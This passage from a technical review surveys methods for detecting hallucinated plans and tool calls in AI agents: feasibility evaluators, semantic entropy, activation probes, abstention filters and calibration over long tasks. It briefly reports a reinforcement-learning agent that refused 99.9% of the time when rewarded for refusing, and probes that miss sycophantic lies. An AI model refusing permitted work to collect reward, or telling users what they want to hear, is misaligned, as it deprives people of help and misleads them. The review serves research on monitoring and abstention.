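The second method, PERTASK, chooses targets from all the states that the agent has visited in the same task, including those from other episodes. Suppose the agent picked up the shield first in one episode and the sword first in another. PERTASK can take a move from the second episode, when the agent has only the sword, and pair it with a state from the first in which the agent has only the shield. That state is real, but an agent that has the sword can never reach it. PERTASK also provides distant targets that the agent can reach. It can't provide G.1 targets, because it draws only on states that the agent has visited.

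The standard evaluator trained on a mixture:

| Method | Share of training | Main benefit |
|---|---|---|
| EPISODE | 50% | Accurate distances to nearby targets |
| PERTASK | 25% | G.2 targets and distant reachable ones |
| GENERATE | 25% | G.1 targets and some G.2 ones |

EPISODE gets the largest share of the mixture because the amount of training is fixed and nearby reachable targets matter most. The best mixture depends on the environment. Zhao and colleagues chose this one to avoid assuming which kind of infeasible target would be more common.

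A training method that helps the evaluator can harm the generator. The generator proposed G.2 targets significantly more often when trained with EPISODE or PERTASK than with FUTURE, so the researchers used FUTURE for the generator and the mixture for the evaluator. Zhao and colleagues argue that fixing generators case by case can only help so much, but this result suggests that choosing the generator's training data carefully is still worthwhile.

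*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao's doctoral thesis, mentions a possible parallel from board games. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, said in a talk that his team had struggled with delusions in shogi and solved the problem by "trial and error". Zhao guesses that the solution resembled GENERATE.

### What happens after a rejection

The check takes little compute because the evaluator has only three layers and processes each target once. How much compute a rejection adds depends on the planner.

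When the evaluator rejects a simulated state, Dyna cancels the update that would have used it. Even if the evaluator rejects a whole batch of simulated moves, the agent can still learn from its real ones. In the experiments, the evaluator rejected a state if it estimated less than a 5% chance of reaching that state in one step. The formal definition counts any chance above zero as feasible, but a trained network rarely outputs exactly zero, so a working filter needs a cutoff above zero. In an environment where the same action can have several results, a 5% cutoff would also discard some possible but rare outcomes.

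An agent that needs a subgoal immediately has a harder choice. It can get more targets from the generator or explore more at random, but random exploration is a poor fallback near hazards such as lava or a hot stove.

### Eight sets of experiments

The experiments covered three planning agents and two games. The second game, RandDistShift, is a simpler version of SwordShieldMonster in which the agent starts with both items. It has no G.2 targets, so nearly all the difficulty comes from G.1.

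| Experiment | Agent | Game | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skipper | SwordShieldMonster | Delusional plans and success on new maps |
| 2 | LEAP | SwordShieldMonster | Delusional plans and success on new maps |
| 3 | Skipper | RandDistShift | Delusional plans and success on new maps |
| 4 | LEAP | RandDistShift | Delusional plans and success on new maps |
| 5 | Dyna | SwordShieldMonster | Accuracy of values and success on training maps |
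| 6 | Dyna | RandDistShift | Accuracy of values and success on training maps |
| 7 | Random movement | SwordShieldMonster | Accuracy for targets that cover several states |
| 8 | Random movement | RandDistShift | Accuracy for targets that cover several states |

In the main set-up, each agent trained for 1.5 million moves across 50 maps, and the researchers repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds. They then tested Skipper and LEAP on 80 new maps, 20 at each of four difficulty levels. Two levels had less lava than the training maps and two had more. In SwordShieldMonster, the agent started each test as far as possible from the monster, without the sword or the shield.

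### Results for Skipper and LEAP

Skipper generates a set of possible subgoals and treats them as points on a map. It estimates the reward and travel time between each pair, calculates the best route, and heads for the first point on it. The original Skipper also learns to estimate which points it can reach, but these estimates are often wrong for hallucinated subgoals.

In SwordShieldMonster, about 3% of the generator's targets were G.1 and about 5% were G.2. Skipper considered about 24 candidates at a time. If the generator's mistakes were independent, about 86% of these sets would contain at least one infeasible target.

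With the evaluator, Skipper chose both kinds of infeasible target significantly less often and did better on the new maps. It also estimated distances to faraway, reachable targets more accurately. Zhao and colleagues plot the changes in delusional plans and success but give no percentages in the text, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

LEAP plans a whole chain of subgoals. It starts with 512 possible chains, then repeatedly keeps the best ones and generates variations on them. A single impossible subgoal ruins a chain, but it can also make the chain look better by providing a false shortcut. LEAP is therefore an especially clear case of search finding a filter's mistakes. On the usual 12-by-12 grid in SwordShieldMonster, LEAP failed so often that the results were hard to analyze, so the researchers switched to an 8-by-8 grid.

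The evaluator reduced LEAP's delusional plans in both games and improved its performance on new maps. The improvement was significantly larger in RandDistShift. Skipper gained less there because even a version trained only with EPISODE already did well.

The researchers also tried mixtures of just two methods. In general, more GENERATE led to fewer mistakes about G.1 targets, and more PERTASK led to fewer about G.2 targets. For Skipper, EPISODE with PERTASK gave the best results on new maps in SwordShieldMonster, where G.2 targets are the main difficulty, and EPISODE with GENERATE did best in RandDistShift.

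LEAP did not fit this pattern. Its best mixture in SwordShieldMonster was EPISODE with GENERATE, probably because that mixture gave the most accurate distances to reachable targets. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better distance estimates, which would help a planner even if the generator never hallucinated. The experiments don't separate this effect from the benefit of rejecting bad targets.

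### Results for Dyna and for larger targets

According to Zhao and colleagues, Jafferjee and colleagues had already shown that Dyna benefits from rejecting updates based on hallucinated states. But the earlier work used an oracle, a filter that a real agent wouldn't have because it needs access to the true answers. Zhao and colleagues replaced the oracle with their learned evaluator.

In both games, Dyna's values came closer to the correct ones and its performance on the training maps improved significantly. The share of updates that the evaluator rejected levelled off as the evaluator and generator learned. The researchers did not compare performance on new maps, because agents that use a model only to train their values tend to generalize less well than agents that plan each decision.

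In the last two experiments, the agent only had to come within one square of a target to count as reaching it, so each target covered up to five states. The agent moved at random, so these experiments tested the evaluator's accuracy but not its effect on behaviour. The evaluator's estimates approached the true distances in both games.

### Beyond grid games

In a grid game, the test h can check whether two states are identical. A robot's camera almost never records the same image twice, so its test needs some tolerance. If the tolerance is too wide, near misses count as successes and the evaluator learns to accept impossible targets. If it is too narrow, even successful attempts count as failures and the evaluator learns to reject every target.

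Zhao and colleagues tried to solve this for DreamerV2, an agent that turns images into lists of numbers and uses a world model to imagine what will happen next. They compared lists x and y using the Mahalanobis distance:

distance = √((x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y))

Here Σ describes how much the numbers normally vary and how they vary together. A difference of 2 counts for more in a number that usually varies by 0.1 than in one that usually varies by 10. Two states matched only if the agent also predicted similar rewards and values for them.

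The evaluator then checked each sequence of imagined states and rejected those that were unlikely to follow from the state before, or that the agent seemed unable to reach from its real starting point. The agent left the rejected states out of its value calculations but kept the reliable parts of the sequence.

The evaluator made almost no difference to performance in preliminary tests on Atari games with 100,000 interactions. Zhao and colleagues think DreamerV2's internal representation was still changing too much for the evaluator to keep up, and they lacked the computing power for longer tests. Their explanation is plausible, but the only positive evidence comes from two closely related grid games.

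The new maps in those games were also only mildly OOD, because the lava moved around but touching it always ended the game. According to the thesis, its methods don't apply when the local rules change or are unknown. For example, if a robot that learned to cook on a gas hob had to use an induction hob, some of its pans would no longer heat up. Its evaluator could still confidently accept the goal of boiling water in one of those pans.

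Collecting enough experience could be another obstacle. A robot making one move per second would need more than 17 days of continuous operation to make 1.5 million moves.

None of the experiments used a language model. GENERATE would be easy to apply to one, since it needs only the model's proposals and a record of what the agent did. The test h would be much harder to build. For a goal such as "the tea is ready", the agent might need another language model to judge whether it had succeeded. If that model wrongly classified the attempt as a success, the update rule would set the remaining distance to 0, and the evaluator would learn that an impossible goal was one step away.

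## Detecting a hallucinated action before it is executed

A feasibility estimator learns from a long record of one agent's attempts. An agent that is about to make a bank transfer rarely has such a record, and people don't want it to build one by trial and error. A filter can instead look for signs of uncertainty in the language model that proposed the action. The action is usually a function call, a line of code that names a tool and gives its inputs, such as an amount and an account number.

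Researchers developed most of these checks for question answering. Some are less useful for function calls because the calls are more rigid than answers.

### The available signals

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave each token as it wrote the call. Adding the logarithms gives the log-probability of the whole call:

log P(call) = Σ log p(tokenᵢ)

A low probability for the whole call suggests that the model could easily have written something else. The average per token is less sensitive, because one doubtful token lowers it only slightly when many others are certain. If 19 tokens have a probability of 1 and one has a probability of 0.3, the whole call has a probability of 0.3, but the geometric mean per token is 0.94.

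To get a model's stated confidence, a developer can ask for a percentage, or show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true, and use the probability of the reply "True" as the score. The second method is called P(True). *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the wording of the question adds uncertainty of its own.

Sampling agreement means running the same request several times, with some randomness, and checking how often the results match. Semantic entropy is a version of this that compares meanings instead of wording. Another signal comes from a probe on the model's activations, like those that Kramár and colleagues trained to detect misuse.

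| Signal | Access needed | Extra cost per action | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Probability of each token | Almost none | None |
| Stated confidence | Text, plus token probabilities for P(True) | One short query | None, or a few in the prompt |
| Sampling agreement | Text | Several more generations | None |
| Semantic entropy | Text, for the version that counts answers | Often ten generations, plus comparisons between them | None |
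| Probe | Internal activations | Almost none | Hundreds to tens of thousands |

Companies that provide models over the internet often return only text, so their customers may have to rely on the model's stated confidence or on repeated samples. Repeated sampling is expensive for an agent that takes hundreds of actions.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, wanted to catch answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, in the sense that another run could easily have produced a different one. Their method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates

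SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

where P(c) is the probability of meaning c. The simplest version sets P(c) to the share of the samples in that group. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which a second language model judges.

Suppose the tea-making robot's model answers the question "What should the water boil in?" ten times. Seven answers name the electric kettle, two name a pan and one names the microwave. The semantic entropy is

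−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers named the kettle and 2.30 if every answer named something different. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded answers that all named the kettle would also score 2.30.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its average AUROC was 0.790 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording, 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a trained probe. The grouping step sometimes goes wrong. In one case it put "1 October 1998" and "1998" in separate groups, which made a correct answer look uncertain.

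Later work has reduced the computation required. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) gets the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a probe to estimate semantic entropy from the model's activations. Ou and colleagues compared 21 methods on trivia, mathematics and programming and found that two other measures of agreement did best overall, although the results depended on the task.

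### Why repeated calls reveal less than repeated answers

Repeated sampling loses its advantage for function calls. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) tested eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test in which the model gets a request and a list of available functions. The table gives the average AUROC for telling right calls from wrong ones.

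| Signal | Solvable requests | Including requests that no function fits |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole call | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Average token probability | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Length of the call | 0.61 | 0.49 |

This version of semantic entropy grouped only identical calls. Grouping calls that differ only in the order of their settings raised the first figure to 0.74. With 30 samples, or with more random sampling, semantic entropy did roughly as well as the probability of the whole call on solvable requests, but it still did worse when no function fitted the request.

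Ye and colleagues attribute the result to how little freedom a function call allows. The average token probability was 0.97 in function calls and 0.71 in answers to ordinary questions. In one wrong call, a model added an unwanted setting, "year=1882", to a search for a sculpture by Rodin. The repeated samples all contained the same mistake and differed only in punctuation, but the token probability still dipped slightly at the word "year".

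The lowest token probability came closest to the actual chance that a call was right, but a different signal was best at separating right calls from wrong ones. Poor calibration is a smaller problem than poor discrimination, because a developer can rescale a score to improve its calibration without changing which calls rank highest.

The poor result for P(True) may not apply to the largest models. Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) seemed to improve with model size.

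### The "I Don't Know" filter

Broecker, del Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *The "I Don't Know" Filter*, combine several of these signals in one learned filter. It works in four steps:

1. The agent responds to the same request between two and five times, which produces a group of function calls.
2. Software turns the group into a list of features. Some come from the text of the calls, some from the token probabilities and some from the model's final internal state. Many of them measure how far apart the calls are.
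3. A random forest, a collection of decision trees whose predictions the software combines, estimates how unreliable the group is.
4. If the estimate is above a threshold, the filter replaces the call with "I don't know". Otherwise the call goes ahead.

To get training data, the researchers took four sets of Python tasks from the Berkeley test and had GPT-4.1 mini write five new questions for each task, all with the same correct calls. They labelled a group as correct only if every call in it was correct.

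They also propose a score that penalizes wrong calls, since most tests reward guessing:

score = (correct − incorrect) / total

A correct call counts as 1, a wrong call as −1 and abstaining as 0, so the score runs from −1 to 1. A call with probability p of being right adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining is better when p is below 0.5. That cutoff would be far too lenient for bank transfers, but Broecker and colleagues say that developers can change the penalty for a wrong call. The researchers set the filter's threshold to maximize the score on the training data.

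The table gives the scores for an agent running on Llama 3.2 3B.

| Test | No filter | Filter, text features only | Filter, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| APIGen | 0.342 | 0.453 | 0.541 |
| No offered function applies | 0.025 | 0.042 | 0.229 |
| Python, one function offered | 0.710 | 0.685 | 0.743 |
| Python, several functions offered | 0.700 | 0.725 | 0.760 |
| Python, several calls needed | 0.570 | 0.625 | 0.670 |
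| Python, several of both | 0.320 | 0.465 | 0.490 |
| JavaScript | 0.280 | 0.360 | 0.380 |
| Java | −0.100 | 0.050 | −0.010 |

The researchers used 10,000 synthetic tasks from APIGen, a separate collection. If the unfiltered agent never abstained, its score of 0.342 means it got about 67 of every 100 requests right and 33 wrong. A perfect filter would then raise the score to 0.67. The actual rise of about 0.20 could come from blocking 20 wrong calls and no right ones, or 30 wrong calls and 10 right ones. Both filters would get the same score, though users might prefer one to the other.

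When no offered function applied and the agent should have called nothing, text features hardly helped, but adding token probabilities raised the score from 0.042 to 0.217. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that token probabilities contain information that repeated calls miss.

On the Java tasks, the filter with all its features did slightly worse than an agent that always abstained, which would score 0. Broecker and colleagues think Llama was so bad at these tasks that its outputs contained no reliable signal.

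The four Python tests are weaker evidence than they seem, because the training data included the same functions and the same correct calls, paired with new questions. APIGen and the tests with no applicable function are closer to what an agent would face with new tools, and the gains were largest on those two.

A filter trained on one model's calls also worked on another's, usually with only a small loss in performance. The Llama agent did best with a filter trained on calls from Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, though the researchers are unsure whether that was due to chance. All three models had about 3 to 4 billion parameters. The tests covered single responses, so the results don't show how the filter would affect a long task.

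### When every sample has the same error

In one test, the agent had to average a list of decimal numbers. All five of its sampled calls treated the decimals as whole numbers, and the filter accepted the calls because they agreed with each other. The filter can also block a correct call because the sampled calls contain the same formula in different notation, such as "3x^2" and "3*x^2".

Agreement between samples measures how stable an output is. Suppose a model has learned a false belief and repeats it in 98% of samples. About 82% of the time, ten samples will all agree and have a semantic entropy of 0, as if the belief were true. Taking more samples only gives a better estimate of what the model tends to write. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method isn't designed for such errors.

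*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines why hallucinations are hard to detect. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the two names often appear together. In the paper's example, the same association gives the right answer about where he studied. When the model has no information about a person, it has to guess.

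The researchers separated these two kinds of error by preventing the model from using the subject's name when it chose the next word. If this changed the output at least as much as it did for a typical correct answer, they classed the error as a false association, and otherwise as a guess. They then measured how well different signals distinguished each kind from correct answers in Llama 3 8B.

| Signal | AUROC for guesses | AUROC for false associations |
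|---|---|---|
| Probe on the final token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Token probability | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Token probability was useless for detecting false associations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the model's activations mainly reflect whether it is recalling something, correctly or not. They report that methods based on agreement also detect false associations poorly.

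False associations made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects but 1% of answers about the least popular. A detector tested on obscure trivia could therefore score much better than it would in an ordinary kitchen, where an agent's typical error might be to assume that a shelf holds a teapot. The study covered only short factual statements and two small models, so the percentages may not apply to agents.

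Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) were more optimistic about what activations contain in an earlier study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions, including some where the model usually gave the same wrong answer. But a probe can choose the right answer only if it is among the samples. When the researchers trained probes to recognize questions that the model consistently got wrong, the AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67.

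### Whether probes work on new tasks

Orgad and colleagues also tested whether probes transfer across ten datasets, ranging from trivia to mathematics and film reviews. A probe trained on one dataset usually did better than chance on another, but most of that advantage disappeared when they compared the probe with token probabilities, which need no training. Probes transferred well mainly between tasks that require similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall.

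In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. They got better transfer by using larger and more varied training data, with about 25,000 labelled samples. Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the samples by searching the web to check the names, dates and citations in long answers and marking the ones it could not support.

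On long answers by Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. A stronger version, which adds small trainable parts to the language model, reached 0.90. It did equally well on medical questions that were not in its training data and scored 0.88 on mathematics problems, even though it was trained to detect invented names and facts. Probes trained on one model also worked on text from other models, with an AUROC typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower.

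Probes trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, however many training examples they had. The labels were also imperfect. In a test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling process found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

Newer results are mixed:

- *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) finds that probes on Llama 3.3 70B transfer well among five kinds of true and false statement but miss sycophantic lies, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. Training on all the kinds together worked well on all of them.
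- *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes with almost perfect scores on simple facts gave reversed verdicts on sentences containing "not". This happened with activations from early layers of the model, and the problem went away in the middle layers.
- *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 for dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries. The training data had included summaries, so a familiar type of task did not guarantee good transfer.

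All these tests used text. *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection* (Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on tool calls instead. The probes combine activations from the function's name, its arguments and the end of the call, and can block the call before it runs.

The probe caught only 53% of the hallucinated calls made by OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The headline recall of 0.86 is higher because it averages over correct and hallucinated calls. Comparing three repeated calls caught 79% of the hallucinated ones, with almost no false alarms. For Qwen 7B, the probe caught 62% of hallucinated calls, but only 34% of its alarms were correct. Its overall accuracy on that model was 74%, compared with 83% for a filter that passed every call.

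Healy and colleagues' strong result for repeated calls seems to conflict with Ye and colleagues' findings. The studies used different models and tasks, and Healy's tasks were mostly calculations. A developer would therefore need to test both signals on the agent's own tools. Healy and colleagues leave tests on new tools to future work.

### What abstention costs

A filter can make an agent more accurate by blocking some of its calls. Ye and colleagues measured accuracy after blocking the 30% of calls with the least certain token probabilities. On the hardest Python tasks, accuracy rose from 79% to 86%. That means that out of 100 calls, the filter blocked about 11 wrong ones and 19 right ones, and let about 10 wrong ones through.

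Blocking 19 correct web searches to prevent 11 bad ones would make little sense, since a bad search does little harm. Blocking payments at the same ratio could be reasonable, especially if the agent can ask the user to confirm instead of giving up.

Obeso and colleagues found an even greater loss in question answering. They stopped Llama 3.3 70B whenever any token's probe score passed a threshold, and had it reply "I don't know". Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of a set of difficult factual questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Using the probe to reduce hallucinations meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers, much as in the simulation that Yona and colleagues described. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical for real use.

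### Training models to abstain

Developers can also train the generator to abstain, most simply by showing it examples of questions it should refuse. This avoids the need for a separate filter. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama on 1,000 of its guesses and 1,000 of its correct answers. The model then refused 82% of new questions where it would have guessed, but only 28% of those where it had a false association. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training on false associations instead of guesses raised the refusal rate on false-association questions only to 33%.

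Reinforcement learning can teach abstention by rewarding it, but the size of the reward is hard to set. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tested this on agents that search for information. Training on examples alone left refusal rates at around 10% to 13%. When the researchers trained an agent from scratch by reinforcement learning, with a reward of just 0.05 for refusing, it refused 99.9% of the time. If the reward for a correct answer is 1, refusing brings a higher average reward for any agent that is right less than 5% of the time, so the collapse resembles the one that KARL describes.

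A penalty for wrong answers gives more direct control. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one costs λ and abstaining earns 0, answering is worthwhile only when

p > λ / (1 + λ)

With a penalty of 20 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it has at least a 95% chance of being right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trains separate versions of a model for different penalties, up to 20, so a developer could use a cautious version for payments and a less cautious one for searches. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) similarly finds that changing the reward for "I don't know" shifts the balance between accuracy and hallucination.

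A refusal without an explanation also gives the user little help. *Abstain-R1* (2026) rewards a model for identifying what information is missing as well as for abstaining. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model was competitive with much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, on unanswerable questions, and it kept its strong performance on answerable ones. An agent that did this would ask which of two accounts the user meant before sending the money.

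Most of this training used questions and answers, but an agent may not discover that it should stop until it is partway through a task. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark for agents with tools, includes such cases. Of the 13 other benchmarks in its comparison, only four fully test abstention in the middle of a task.

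## Tracking errors and confidence over many steps

Token probabilities, repeated samples and probes assess one call at a time. In a long task, the error may occur many steps before the call that does the damage, and that call can look reasonable given what the agent has written since the error.

### How an early error becomes a fact

Suppose the tea-making robot misreads the kettle's water gauge and writes "kettle is full" in its notes. Every later prompt includes that line. Given that line, switching on the kettle is a sensible next step, and a filter that reads the same notes has no basis for rejecting it. When the empty kettle clicks off after ten seconds, the robot may conclude that the water has boiled and reach for the cup.

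*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) calls this pattern the "Spiral of Hallucination". An error caused by a gap in the agent's knowledge at one step becomes part of the context it takes as given at the next. The robot was unsure about the gauge only while looking at it, and the false note that remains doesn't record that doubt.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how early such errors happen. They ran two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with up to 50 steps per task. ALFWorld includes an expert planner that can find a plan from any state, so they counted a step as an error if it made the remaining plan longer.

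In runs that contained an error, the first error came about 35% of the way through for Qwen and 20% for Llama. Both models gave that action an average confidence of about 0.85. In roughly six out of ten of these runs, the agent later got back to within its original distance of the goal, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's ended in success. Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rate to the steps spent undoing the damage. Harder tasks would also produce both more errors and more failures, so some of the link between the two may not be causal. Either way, a monitor that waits until the task is visibly failing will often warn too late.

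### Ten steps at 90%

Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed. The agent gets each step right 90% of the time and gives each a confidence of 90%, so its confidence in single steps is perfectly calibrated. The chance of finishing the task still depends on how the errors fall:

- If errors are independent, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.
- If errors always coincide, so that a bad run goes wrong at every step, it is 90%.
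- If no two errors ever occur in the same run, every run contains exactly one, and the chance is zero.

The step confidences are identical in all three cases.

Lin and colleagues define the two kinds of calibration formally. Let Yₜ be 1 if step t succeeds and Y be 1 if the whole task succeeds. Let cₜ be the agent's confidence in step t, and Rₜ its estimate, after t steps, that the task will succeed. Then

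step calibration: P(Yₜ = 1 | cₜ = p) = p

trajectory calibration: P(Y = 1 | Rₜ = r) = r, for each t separately

Multiplying perfectly calibrated step confidences can provably give an estimate for the whole task that is too high or too low. The proof uses two steps that depend on the same coin flip. Each has a 50% chance of success, so the product is 25%. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, the true chance that the task succeeds is 50%. If one succeeds only on heads and the other only on tails, the task always fails.

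For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

With two 90% steps and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 85.5% instead of 81%.

For longer tasks, the correct product is q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T, where qₖ is the chance that step k succeeds given that every earlier step did. Using the ordinary success rates pₖ instead gives an error of at most

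|q₂ − p₂| + |q₃ − p₃| + … + |q_T − p_T|

This limit becomes useless for long tasks. In a representative 20-step case, it exceeds 1 once the correlations reach about 0.13.

The result assumes that one failed step means a failed task, which isn't true of an agent that can retry. A developer could instead count a step as successful if the task can still succeed after it. The product would then be right by definition, but labelling a single step would be as hard as predicting how the task will end.

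In ALFWorld, errors tended to occur together. Multiplying Qwen's success rates for each of the first 20 steps gave a 49% chance of completing them all without an error, but the actual rate was 62%. Over 50 steps, the calculated chance was 14% and the actual rate was 27%.

A working agent has to multiply its stated confidences, though, and overconfidence can make the product too high. Lin and colleagues tested this on chains of four unrelated questions. The average calibration error was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the chains. In the one condition with a measurable correlation between errors, overconfidence about single answers had about ten times the effect of the correlation. A trained formula that combined the same confidences, without modelling any correlation, removed most of the error. For short chains like these, correcting overconfidence therefore matters much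 more than modelling how the errors depend on each other.

### A score for forecasts during the task

An agent can also forecast the outcome directly, by stating at each step how likely it is to finish the task. Lin and colleagues propose a score for such forecasts called Trajectory-Checkpoint Expected Calibration Error, or TC-ECE. It works like the calibration error that Pham and colleagues measured for guardrails, but the bins hold forecasts from chosen points in many runs:

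TC-ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) × |success rate in bin m − average forecast in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of forecasts in bin m and n is the total. The score needs only the final outcome of each run, so nobody has to label individual steps.

Pooling forecasts from different points in a run can hide large errors. Suppose an agent always forecasts a 70% chance of success. At step 2, 90% of its runs eventually succeed. By step 40, only the difficult runs are left, and 50% of those succeed. With equal numbers of forecasts from the two steps, the average success rate is 70% and the TC-ECE is zero, although the agent was off by 20 percentage points at each step. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap, the average forecast minus the success rate, for different parts of the run.

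They compare the agent's forecasts with a simple baseline formula that predicts success only from the number of steps taken so far. The formula can't use the run's total length because a live monitor wouldn't have it yet.

### Stated confidence over 3 steps and over 50

Lin and colleagues tested four models on a short task and a long one. The short task was HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several articles. Models were limited to six steps and took about three on average. The long task was ALFWorld. Positive gaps in the table mean overconfidence.

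| Model | Task | Success rate | TC-ECE | Early gap (points) | Late gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | HotpotQA | 65.7% | 0.125 | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | HotpotQA | 71.7% | 0.248 | +24.5 | +60.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ALFWorld | 51.4% | 0.209 | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ALFWorld | 31.7% | 0.650 | +30.1 | +83.2 |

All four models were much too confident late in the run, when a warning would matter most. Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts, so it is less reliable than the other three.

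In ALFWorld, successful runs tend to finish early, so a run still going at step 41 is probably failing. The step-count formula reflected this, unlike the agents' own forecasts. The formula's AUROC was 0.755 for Qwen3.5 and 0.768 for Llama, compared with 0.533 and 0.293 for the forecasts. Llama's forecasts were worse than chance, so a filter using them would have done better by reversing them.

Stated confidence did better on HotpotQA, where nearly all runs had a similar length. Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs better than the step count did, though they were much worse calibrated. For Qwen2.5, the two were too close to separate. A developer would have to test stated confidence on the agent's own tasks before relying on it.

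The usual remedy for poor calibration is to rescale the forecasts to match past outcomes. Rescaling reduced Qwen2.5's TC-ECE to 0.028 but hardly changed the late overconfidence. It reduced Llama's TC-ECE to below 0.001 by making nearly every forecast the same, which doesn't help identify the runs that will fail.

The ALFWorld agents also reported their confidence in each action when asked. These figures were too low throughout, even as the agents' forecasts for the whole task became far too high, so one kind of confidence can't be used to correct the other without checking both. The long runs used only small open models, and these errors may be much larger or smaller in stronger agents.

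### Finding the step that went wrong

A low forecast can stop a run, but repairing the run requires knowing how far back to go. If the robot returns only to when it switched on the kettle, the false note about the water will still be there.

In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can find the source of an error. They collected 693 trajectories from seven agent systems, averaging 7.6 steps each, and 443 of them contained a hallucination. They defined the source as the earliest step that, if corrected before rerunning the rest, would make the wrong final answer right. In the kettle example, that step is the misreading of the gauge.

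Human annotators applied this definition by tracing errors backward, with suggestions from language models that had the correct answers. They initially agreed on the responsible step 77.9% of the time and settled the rest by discussion.

Liu and colleagues then gave 13 models the complete trajectories. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finding the step responsible for the hallucination in 41.1% of the hallucinated trajectories, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. The second column below shows the average for five proprietary models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

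| Source of the error | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proprietary average |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 64.4% | 54.9% |
| False information from the user | 50.7% | 47.9% |
| Retrieval | 45.1% | 34.6% |
| Planning | 25.4% | 26.9% |
| Tool use | 14.6% | 11.6% |

Tool errors may be hard because the model has to work out what state each call left the environment in. The annotators agreed more often on the tool-use tasks (85.4%) than on any others, so the errors don't seem to be inherently ambiguous.

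Accuracy also fell as trajectories got longer. GPT-5 found the responsible step in 40.3% of trajectories with up to five steps but only 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Showing the model one step at a time, and stopping at the first step it judged to be hallucinated, raised its overall accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7% but used more than three times as many tokens.

These scores understate how well models would do on ordinary errors, because Liu and colleagues removed the easy cases. They had four models judge every trajectory and dropped the ones on which all four agreed. These four were among the 13 models tested, so the selection may have lowered their scores in particular. All 13 date from 2025 or earlier, and current models may do considerably better.

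### Acting on doubt before the error spreads

It would be better to deal with the doubt about the gauge before it turns into a note. In *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zhang and colleagues have the agent give a confidence between 0 and 1 with every action, along with a short explanation of its doubts. The method needs no training and works as follows:

1. The agent stores its confidence and explanation in memory next to the action, so later prompts contain the doubt as well as the claim.
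2. If the confidence is below a threshold, usually between 0.8 and 0.95, the agent holds back the action. A new prompt quotes the explanation and tells the agent to address it.
3. The agent writes three alternatives, each with its own confidence. The score of an action is the sum of the confidences of the alternatives that propose it, divided by three.
4. If the best score is still too low and the agent has been working from only its last few steps, it loads the full history and tries again.

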